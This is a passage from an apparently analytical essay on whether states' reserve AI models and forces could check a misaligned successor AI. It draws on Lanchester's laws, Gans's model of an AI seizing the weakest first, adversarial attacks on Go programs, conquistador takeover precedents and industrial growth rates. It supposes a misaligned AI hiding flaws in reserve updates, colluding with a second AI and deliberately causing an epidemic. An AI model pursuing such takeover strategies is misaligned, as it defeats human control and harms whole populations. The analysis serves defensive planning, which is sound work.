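Good test scores don't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A campaign against hidden reserves would take much longer than an office task, and opponents would try to make it fail.

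The index also leaves out what each side owns. A model that scores 132 could help to operate a power station that the successor AI needs, and a score of 174 doesn't by itself remove a missile. The energy, chips and machinery available to the successor would affect how much of its lead it could use. But the index might also understate the danger. Open-weight models are further behind on cyber tasks than on the general index, and a frozen model might be furthest behind at the skills an attacker would use. A relevant measure would require testing old models against new ones in realistic contests, such as having the older model find and repair flaws in a network while the newer one attacks it.

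### Updating the reserves brings back the rivalry

States could shorten the lag by continuing to improve their reserve models, but each would then need its own researchers, chips and training runs, which the joint project was supposed to replace. A reserve AI four months behind the successor is a much better safeguard than one three years behind, but its owner might also be able to overtake the successor within months of leaving the treaty. The other states can't easily tell whether a good reserve model is insurance or preparation for a new race, so they have a reason to improve theirs too.

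The states could ask the successor AI to build the updates, which would keep the states out of one another's laboratories. But if the successor is misaligned, it could hide flaws in the updates or build its own goals into them. Using a year-old version of the successor as the reserve would keep the gap to about 14 points, but the same problem would arise if that version was already misaligned.

A second joint project, run by separate people and deliberately kept behind the first, might be a better compromise. It would let the states improve one reserve AI together without each suspecting the others' private programs. They would still have two powerful AIs to keep under control, and the second might also be misaligned or cooperate with the first. All the states would also depend on this one reserve, so a single flaw in it could leave them all without help.

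Slowing the successor would limit the gap without updating anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a related proposal that laboratories stop at agreed limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the effort on Anthropic's behalf and publishes the company's loss curve, but points out that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

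A limit on the successor AI would have to cover both stages of training and anything the AI learned on the job. People would also have to measure its ability without relying on its cooperation. States that succeeded in limiting the AI would get less from it than they had hoped, and any state might decide that it could do better alone.

States could instead keep the reserves frozen and plan to restart AI research if something went wrong. They would then be behind by the years of progress they had missed, plus the time needed to reassemble a research program. They might have few engineers who had recently trained a large model, and the successor AI might control most of the chips they needed.

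## How far better play can make up for fewer forces

States whose models have fallen behind may still hope to win on numbers, with more missiles, power stations or trained people than the successor AI can deal with. Whether they can depends on how much skill it takes to make up for each missing unit of force. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a mathematical answer at the start of the First World War. Board games, computer science and colonial history also offer evidence, but none of it comes from a war between an AI and a group of states.

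### Lanchester's laws

Lanchester (1916) argues in *Aircraft in Warfare* that numbers matter more in a fight with rifles than in one with swords. Swordsmen fight roughly one against one, so an army with twice the men can't use twice as many swords at once. Riflemen can all shoot at the same few enemies. The larger side benefits in two ways, because it fires more shots and each of its members receives a smaller share of the enemy's fire.

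Let *A* be the number of units the AI has in a battle and *R* the number of reserve units. Let *α* be the rate at which one AI unit destroys reserve units, *ρ* the rate at which one reserve unit destroys AI units, and *t* time. With rifles, or any weapon that people aim at individual targets, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*ρR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*αA*.

The quantity *αA*² − *ρR*² therefore stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the AI still has units left when the last reserve is gone. So a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its number of units, which is why this is called the square law.

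Suppose the AI has one unit and the states have ten. If the ten fight together, the AI wins only if *α* × 1² is greater than *ρ* × 10², so its unit must be more than 100 times as effective as each of theirs. If it meets them one at a time, each fight uses up only *ρ* of its strength. Ten fights use up 10*ρ*, so being more than ten times as effective is enough. This assumes that an enemy can wear the AI's unit down gradually, as it could a fleet. If the AI can repair all the damage between fights, it only has to be slightly better than a single reserve. Lanchester similarly warns that an enemy that has beaten half of a divided navy may go home, refit and come out again with the advantage.

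His own example is an army of 50,000 that fights armies of 40,000 and 30,000 in turn. The two sides are equal in strength, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combine first, they have nearly twice the strength of the larger one (49 to 25).

More generally, if the AI can meet a force of *R* units in *n* equal parts, the force has a combined strength of only *ρR*²/*n*. At the limit, Lanchester concludes that tiny detachments that each meet a huge army separately in the open can do it almost no harm, however many men they have in total. States with small reserves in hundreds of places would be in this position if each reserve fought separately.

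Under Lanchester's square law, a large advantage in quality can offset only a much smaller disadvantage in numbers. In his example, a machine gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen, but replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 gunners, rather than the 63 that dividing by 16 would suggest. This is because the enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses a RAND analysis of an air war with China in which superior numbers overcome a 27-to-1 advantage in aircraft quality. Under the square law, a little over five times as many aircraft would cancel an advantage of that size.

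### Where the square law stops working

The figure of 100 depends on every reserve being able to see the AI's forces and aim at them. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force offers more targets, so strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. The AI then needs to be only ten times as effective, whether the reserves fight together or apart.

Lanchester's example of 100 machine gunners against 1,200 riflemen shows how much it matters whether the two sides can aim at individuals. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the riflemen lose 16 men for each gunner and are bound to lose. If they advance until they can aim at individuals, they win even if half of them die on the way. Their strength is then 600² = 360,000 against the gunners' 16 × 100² = 160,000. States with many simple weapons would likewise need to find the AI's data centers and power supplies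 and get within reach of them. An AI that could see its targets while remaining hard to find would benefit from concentrating its forces without giving the states the same benefit.

Lanchester also excludes small forces that are hidden or dug in, and many of the reserves that states would want to keep are of this kind. His equations don't fit a cyberattack that disables every missile at once, or a nuclear weapon that destroys a whole base, because neither wears an enemy down unit by unit.

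Historical data give Lanchester's square law little support. According to Stymfal (2022), it became the default for large modern battles after a 1954 study confirmed it with data from Iwo Jima. But Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested the basic Lanchester laws on daily data from two of the largest battles of the Second World War and found that none fit well or consistently better than the others. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests that failed to establish the square law. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, found that air campaigns didn't follow it either, and that air combat works differently for the attacker and the defender.

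So neither 100 nor even ten is a reliable estimate of the advantage a successor AI would need. The arithmetic still shows how much an opponent gains by fighting the reserves separately. Ten states with separate commands and little trust in one another might find it very hard to fight together.

### An AI that grows as it wins

In Lanchester's equations both sides only ever lose units. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a model from economics in which the AI gains from each victory. People differ in strength, *s*, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. A person of strength *s* owns resources *f*(*s*). The AI starts with no strength and can buy strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), so it chooses *y* to make

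∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

as large as possible. The integral is the total wealth of everyone weaker than *y*. If each person's wealth is always greater than the extra cost of becoming strong enough to take it, the AI continues until it owns everything. It also has to be able to pay for each step out of what it has already taken, so it begins with the weakest, who cost it nothing.

Suppose ten states each hold reserves worth 10 units, and the AI must use *n*² units in total to become strong enough to overpower the weakest *n* of them. Going from five states to six would gain it 10 units but use 36 − 25 = 11, so it would stop at five. If each reserve were worth 20 units, it would gain by taking all ten, since even the tenth would require only 19 more units. In this model, the AI has more reason to seize reserves when they are more valuable. A state might be safer with equipment that is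 hard to seize and of little use to a new owner, which is truer of a hand pump than of a data center full of modern chips.

Gans assumes that the weak can't form coalitions and that the strong lose nothing by using power. So in the model, no group of states can help the first victim, and no victim can do any damage before it loses. Reserves are supposed to make both possible, so the model is better at explaining how an AI could start from a weak position than at predicting whether states would let it continue. To stop it, states would have to treat an attack on the weakest of them as an attack on all, and do so early.

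Gans's main conclusion is hopeful. He assumes that an AI's best way to gain power is to build a second AI that specializes in gaining it. The first AI decides not to do this, because the second would soon be stronger and could take its resources. Gans accepts that this restraint disappears if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. A successor AI would also have less need of restraint at the beginning, because the states would already have given it a good deal of power.

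### Fighting and surviving

Dispersal looks much better if the reserves only have to survive. If a state has 20 reserves and each has an independent 10% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is 88%. Twenty submarines in different parts of an ocean might be too scattered to win a battle, but one survivor could be enough to retaliate.

Common-mode failure lowers that figure. If a single flaw decides the fate of all 20, the chance that any survive is 10%. If there is a 50% chance of such a flaw, the chance that any survive is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 88%, or about 49%. If there is a 90% chance of one, it is about 18%.

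The average number of survivors is two in all these cases, so a planner who looks only at averages would miss the danger of a shared flaw. When the reserves share a flaw, all 20 survive one time in ten and none survive the rest of the time.

The result also depends heavily on how many survivors a state needs. If it takes at least three to do the AI serious harm, independent reserves provide that many only about 32% of the time.

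A state therefore has to choose whether its reserves are meant to win battles or to ensure that something survives. To win battles, it should bring them together, but this makes them easier to find and destroy all at once. If it wants some to survive, it should spread them out and make them as different as possible, though the survivors may be too weak to defeat anything.

### Chess against a crowd and against a handicap

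In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join in. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day for each move, four young players to advise them and a public forum for discussion. They played the move that got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

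The crowd that played Kasparov did far better than its average member would have, mainly because a few dedicated analysts, above all the American teenager Irina Krush, did much of the analysis and many others followed their advice. Another 50,000 voters would probably not have made it much stronger. The crowd also planned in public, where Kasparov could read the discussion. States that had to coordinate their reserves over networks run by the successor AI would have the same problem. But one game can't show how often such a crowd would lose, and Kasparov began with as many pieces as his opponents, so the game doesn't show how far better play can make up for fewer forces.

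Games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces are a more direct test. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions trained for such games. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event in which strong club players and masters faced Leela in slow games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook and won 18, drew eight and lost five of them, although it was moving at blitz speed and playing up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the program, estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would score 50% against it with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would do so with an extra knight.

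People do much worse when they have to hurry. In three-minute games with two seconds added per move, Leela played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in another match at knight odds, the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six, with all six losses in the section played at three minutes plus two seconds.

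*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports the latest results, which are for a larger handicap. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz series in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and one second added per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, finished ahead, by 20–14.

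Leela often kept the position closed, so that its opponents couldn't see how to win without giving back material. They needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. In Jerusalem, no human won with an accuracy score below 97% (the score compares a player's moves with a chess engine's), and some lost with scores above 90%. Leela turned a lost position into a won one by setting problems until its opponent made a few mistakes. An AI might similarly wear down a government that had to make hundreds of correct decisions quickly.

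Participants in the 2026 challenge also noticed that draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was far behind. Most of them played on because a draw didn't help them win the prize. A state that only wants to keep the AI from taking control might be satisfied with the equivalent of a draw, so the scores may overstate what better play achieves against such an opponent.

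The handicaps are also small compared with Lanchester's example. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points. Leela has 34 points against 39 when it plays without a rook, and 30 against 36 when it plays without its queen and the opponent lacks a knight. These ratios are rough, because Kaufman thinks the scale suits endgames better than the opening. Leela has overcome a shortage of about a sixth, which is far smaller than the disadvantage of fighting at one to ten. Both players can also see all the pieces, whereas a state can try to hide its reserves.

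### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

Go provides the best evidence that a much weaker player can beat a superhuman one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo misjudges as safe, then capturing the ring. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

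This result counts against the view that a wide gap in general ability rules out defeat. A successor AI might also have a blind spot, and the states might find it.

However, the attackers had advantages that the states probably wouldn't have. They could show KataGo's network any position and see how it would respond, the version they attacked never changed, and they could lose as many practice games as they needed. If states probed the successor AI for a fatal weakness, it could notice the pattern, repair the flaw or react before they finished. The reserves are more like KataGo, since a frozen model or an old missile control system stays the same for years while the AI looks for its weaknesses.

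The flaw has been hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against each of three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

- KataGo's developer had added positions with the dangerous ring to its training. One new attacker found a different trick and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo. Another used a new form of the ring to win 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.
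- The researchers put a defender through nine rounds of training against an attacker that kept improving. It learned to beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions.
- They built a strong Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted from the old one.

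Defending against one known attack took little effort, but the defenses didn't carry over to small variations that human players handle easily. This counts against the idea that a capable system will have removed its own weaknesses by the time it matters. The ring attack also worked against Go programs built by different teams, probably because they had all learned in a similar way. If the states' reserve models come from the same few laboratories and learn from similar data, one attack might work on most of them, which would be a common-mode failure.

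States could use that similarity themselves by keeping an early copy of the successor AI on an isolated computer and searching it for flaws without the successor noticing. Some of these flaws might persist in the later version. The Go results suggest that states would be better off with several attacks that exploit such flaws than with one, and that they couldn't count on any of them working against a version they had never tested. Even if an attack worked, the AI might recover and learn from it, since losing one encounter needn't end a war the way it ends a game of Go.

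### Many weaker models against one stronger model

The reserves might include many copies of an older AI. If each copy solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* copies solves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would find a solution within 100 attempts about 63% of the time, and within 500 attempts about 99% of the time.

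*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, tested how much a model gains from repeated attempts. The model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt systems of the time. Automatic tests showed which repairs worked. On mathematical problems without such a test, the model usually produced a correct answer somewhere among its many attempts, but the usual methods of picking it out stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

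More attempts don't help when *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is zero. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes.

Having the copies work together produces mixed results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already fairly good at the task.

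Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that self-organizing teams of language models did up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was best. The models tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead, which would help states that suspected some of their reserve models of working for the successor.

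These results suggest that a large number of old models in the reserves would be most useful for work that people can divide up and check, such as searching software for flaws, and less useful for planning a long campaign against a better planner. However, neither the bug-finding nor the planning tasks involved an opponent, and the successor AI could run many copies of a better model on the same kinds of work.

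### Problems that whole fields had left open

In mathematics, better work can succeed where long effort has not. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, before people proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. That same month, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

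Another result is more worrying for people who rely on expert opinion about what is possible. Most specialists believed that nobody could multiply two very long *n*-digit numbers in fewer than about *n* log *n* steps. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts how OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October 2026 that takes very slightly fewer. The specialists had never proved their limit, and believed in it because they had long failed to beat it. A navy's confidence that nobody can track its submarines may also rest on past failures rather than proof.

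These successes were selected from a much larger number of attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). That is an astonishing result in mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but an AI that planned to disarm several nuclear powers would need to succeed far more often.

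A computer can also check a finished proof but not a war plan, and mathematicians don't face an opponent who moves and hides while they work. The proofs are therefore good evidence that a better mind can find what a whole profession has missed, but only weak evidence that it could use what it finds against people trying to stop it. They are most relevant to military problems that contain a mathematical one, such as codebreaking.

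### The conquistadors

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are evidence from real wars, in which small forces overthrew empires that fought back. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of his own army. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues that a small group whose technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not enormously so, can sometimes conquer a large region quickly.

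The Spaniards won with local help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned to besiege it, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had fought for decades. Counting only the Spaniards makes the ratio of forces look far more extreme than it was. Pizarro also found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule.

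Disease also helped the Spaniards win. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital between Cortés's expulsion and his return, and killed the new emperor and much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox seems to have killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived. His sons then fought a civil war over the succession, which had only just ended when Pizarro met the winner. The Spaniards neither planned these epidemics nor understood them. A successor AI could cause one on purpose, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

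Kokotajlo includes the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque partly because his case separates the effect of skill from that of disease. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans, yet Afonso captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with a small fleet and roughly one to two thousand men at a time. Better ships and guns helped him take important ports that his fleet could supply and defend, but he left the large inland states alone, and the Portuguese did not gain control of India.

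Anyone who judged a small expedition's chances by Cortés and Pizarro alone would greatly overestimate them, because the famous conquests are the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

What happened after Atahualpa's capture may be the most useful part of the story for states with reserves. The Inca armies were still largely intact, but their commanders hesitated to attack while the Spaniards held the emperor. Pizarro collected the ransom and then had him killed. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged fewer than 200 of them in Cuzco with tens of thousands of soldiers. By then the Incas had learned to fight cavalry from steep slopes, but the Spaniards had local allies inside the city and reinforcements on the way. Manco withdrew to the forest, where he and his successors kept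 a small independent state until 1572 but never regained the empire.

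## How fast an AI could turn plans into physical power

The conquistadors already had their steel, guns and horses when they landed. A successor AI that invented a better weapon would still need somebody to test, build and deliver it before it could threaten a state's reserves. The fourth premise of the case against reserves is that all this happens before the states can respond. Whether that premise is true depends on which steps an AI can shorten by thinking harder, and on how much of the work people have already done for it.

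### From a design to a working weapon

Suppose the AI has designed a small robot submarine to find and follow larger ones. A simulation can rule out many bad versions, but only where engineers have accurate measurements to put into it, and nobody has measured how sound carries through every stretch of ocean. The AI will first have to test some prototypes in the water to learn whether the design works.

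Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to ask how much intelligence speeds up testing. A searcher picks one idea at a time to try. With probability *β*, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are good, each test succeeds with probability

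*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If one idea in ten is good, each test takes a month, and the robot submarine needs 20 successful tests, a searcher with *β* = 0.1 succeeds in 19% of its tests and needs almost nine years. A searcher with *β* = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and needs 22 months. Even a perfect searcher needs 20 months, because intelligence eliminates only the failed tests. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect searcher took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

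The limit comes partly from how Luuk set up the model, in which each test answers one question and the searcher runs one test at a time. A good experimenter might design a test that answers several questions at once, and MIRI expects a fast thinker to do that. An AI with enough boats could also run tests side by side. Running five at a time would cut the 20 months to four, unless some tests depended on the results of earlier ones.

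Running trials side by side takes equipment, and economists disagree about how much that matters. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* describes growth models in which research depends only on laboratory equipment, so automating the researchers would achieve nothing. He thinks this goes too far, but he also criticizes the usual alternative, which sets no firm limit on how much research people can do in parallel.

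The same dispute arises over AI research, where the equipment is computer chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. In one version, researchers substitute easily, so a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress with existing chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, researchers hardly substitute at all, so extra ones would mostly wait for chips. The data therefore don't show whether an AI's software would improve quickly or slowly after the handover.

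After the tests, the AI needs materials and tools. Thinking helps a great deal here, because the AI can choose parts that factories already make. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, standard machinery arrives within weeks, while some specialized equipment takes more than a year. An AI that designed its submarine around ordinary batteries and motors might save more time than by speeding up any later step.

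A new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish most plants in three to six months. Better planning can stop crews from waiting for one another, but concrete still needs time to harden. A new chip plant also needs a period of adjustment before most of its chips work, and the third part of the series lists this among the delays that physics imposes.

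The factory then needs power. An AI can schedule production for hours when electricity is plentiful and waste less of it, but a new power station is itself a large construction project. An AI can also order supplies early and plan better routes, but a cargo ship still takes weeks to cross the Pacific.

Maintenance is easy to overlook because it comes last. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory because its elbow motor wears out after a week. An AI could predict failures and design parts that are easier to replace, but it would learn how long a motor lasts in salt water mainly by running motors in salt water.

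### How fast an economy without workers could grow

One robot submarine wouldn't threaten a navy, so the AI would have to expand industry to make thousands, along with everything else a campaign needs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and nobody invented anything else. A country that builds more factories today soon runs out of people to staff them, but an automated economy could build robots to do that work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

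His calculation relies on tables in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. A single industry that makes machines is enough to show the idea. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *k* dollars of equipment, and a fraction *δ* of the equipment wears out each year. If the industry turns everything left over into new equipment, it grows at a yearly rate of

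*g* = (1 − *a* − *δk*)/*k*.

With *a* = 0.4, *k* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.1, the rate is 0.65, and output doubles in about 13 months. I​nvented numbers like these prove nothing, but the real tables, which cover about 400 industries, give a similar answer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports these doubling times:

| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Free labor, and factories keep their present hours | 1.1 years |
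| Robots and chips replace workers at expected prices | 1.2 years |
| Robots and chips cost ten times as much | 2.1 years |
| Expected prices, and factories run day and night | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and energy, and delays in building | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, also estimates about a year for the first robot factories, with growth speeding up from there. The third part of the newer series estimates four to eight months if production is redesigned for cheap labor. For example, factories without people don't need offices, and a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may be a better model than a modern one with five, because it uses less machinery per ton of steel.

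Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new equipment takes *L* years to start working, an economy that would have grown at rate *a* without the delay grows at the rate *g* that satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*gL*).

Here *a* is a growth rate. At *a* = 1 and with no delay, output doubles every eight months. A one-year delay raises that to about 15 months. If the AI then makes all its equipment twice as productive, the doubling time falls to ten months, compared with four without the delay. Inventing better machines therefore speeds up growth less and less unless the AI also learns to install them sooner.

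All these rates describe an economy that already consists largely of mines, power stations and machine factories. Machinery is about 1% of American output today, and in the fastest-growing mix it would be 17%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the change would take if people kept their present standard of living. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment, so under the most plausible assumptions its output takes four to five years to double. The next doubling takes only a little over two years. The slow years therefore come first, when states would have the best chance of stopping an AI whose plans they had discovered.

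Oil would run short after the economy had grown about fourfold. Switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to a year and a half, at the series' projected prices for 2030.

Many economists would reject the assumption that machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that weak links limit explosive growth. If production needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back output, however good machines become at the others. Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, the whole workforce could do those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects the last tasks to be automated by then.

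This reply works well for a peaceful economy. In a conflict, though, the AI would need the whole workforce to move into the one job it couldn't do itself, and the workers might refuse.

### An AI economy that starts at 1% of the world

Suppose an AI runs an economy with 1% of world output, which doubles every year, while the other 99% grows by 3% a year. After *t* years the AI's economy has grown to 2ᵗ and the rest to 99 × 1.03ᵗ. They are equal when

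*t* = ln 99 ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.03) ≈ 6.9 years.

After five years the AI's economy is 32 against 115 for the rest, after six it is 64 against 118, and after seven it is 128 against 122. If each doubling takes three years instead of one, the AI's economy passes the rest after almost 23 years. If the first doubling takes four years, as it might for electricity, and each later one takes a year, it passes the rest after about ten years.

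The starting share matters about as much as the doubling time:

| AI's share at the start | Doubles every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 years | 14.5 years | 22.8 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 6.9 years | 10.9 years |
| 30% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |

An AI that started with 10% of the world's output and doubled its own output every three years would catch up with the rest of the world sooner than one that started with 1% and doubled every two years. If states gave a successor AI a third of their industry, they would save it years of growth.

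Total output is a poor measure of military power, though, because the rest of the world produces mostly services and consumer goods. If machinery were 17% of the AI's output and only 1% of everyone else's, as in the American figures, the AI would be making more machinery than the rest of the world in under three years. China's large machinery industry would delay this, but it would probably still happen well before the AI's total output caught up.

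The example also assumes that the rest of the world does nothing. People would notice an economy that doubled every year, since it would need new mines, power lines and factories. In the early years, they would also have most of the world's output to use in stopping it. Binder points out that a two-year head start in such an economy means four times the production, so if states spent two years deciding how to respond, their opponent would be four times as large as when they began.

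Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at a case where everyone has the same technology but larger economies grow faster, because they can put more into research and new machines. If two trading blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows in proportion to the square of its output, the larger will have quadrupled to 240 by the time the smaller has doubled to 80. A bloc that starts with more than half of world output can therefore far outgrow the others without attacking them. Forethought thinks it is possible but unlikely that a single company could do the same. A company with $1 trillion of equipment and nine months before its rivals caught up would have to double that equipment every month to pass the $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

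The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that rivals could copy the leader's robots, since they can take apart any they buy. A treaty that forbids rival AIs would at least keep rivals from copying the AI itself. But Forethought also expects most manufacturing to happen outside the leading country, because most workers and factories are there. A joint successor's factories would likewise be in states that hold reserves, within reach of their soldiers.

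### Robots, chips and power in 2026

Very few of the robots in these models exist yet. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, and 13% into manufacturing. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) counts only 19,100 but classes more than 70% of them as industrial or commercial, so it is unclear how many are doing useful work. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

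A Chinese official expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots this year (Zhang, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). That is twice the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects companies to ship worldwide. Some of the difference may be unsold robots. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes an industry that can now build in volume but has yet to prove that its robots are reliable and cheap enough to be worth buying.

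In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, about 20 million robots are at work four years after full automation. If companies made 50,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would need almost nine years to make that many. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 by 2030. But these slower figures are for robots that can't yet do most jobs. If an AI could operate them well, each would pay for itself within weeks and investors would invest heavily in making more, so present sales are a better guide to where the build-up would start than to how fast it would go.

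Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts five million in the world's factories, 9% more than a year before. At that rate, the number would double every eight years. An AI that already ran car plants could use these robots at once, though most are bolted to the floor to do one job.

AI computing power has grown much faster than the number of robots. Genewein and colleagues estimate that for a decade, spending on AI hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year and the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these increases multiply total computing power nearly fourfold each year, well above the yearly doubling in the growth models. An industry run by people achieved this, partly because AI chips began as a tiny share of what chip plants made. Once AI chips take up most of the plants' capacity, the industry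 can't keep growing by taking a larger share.

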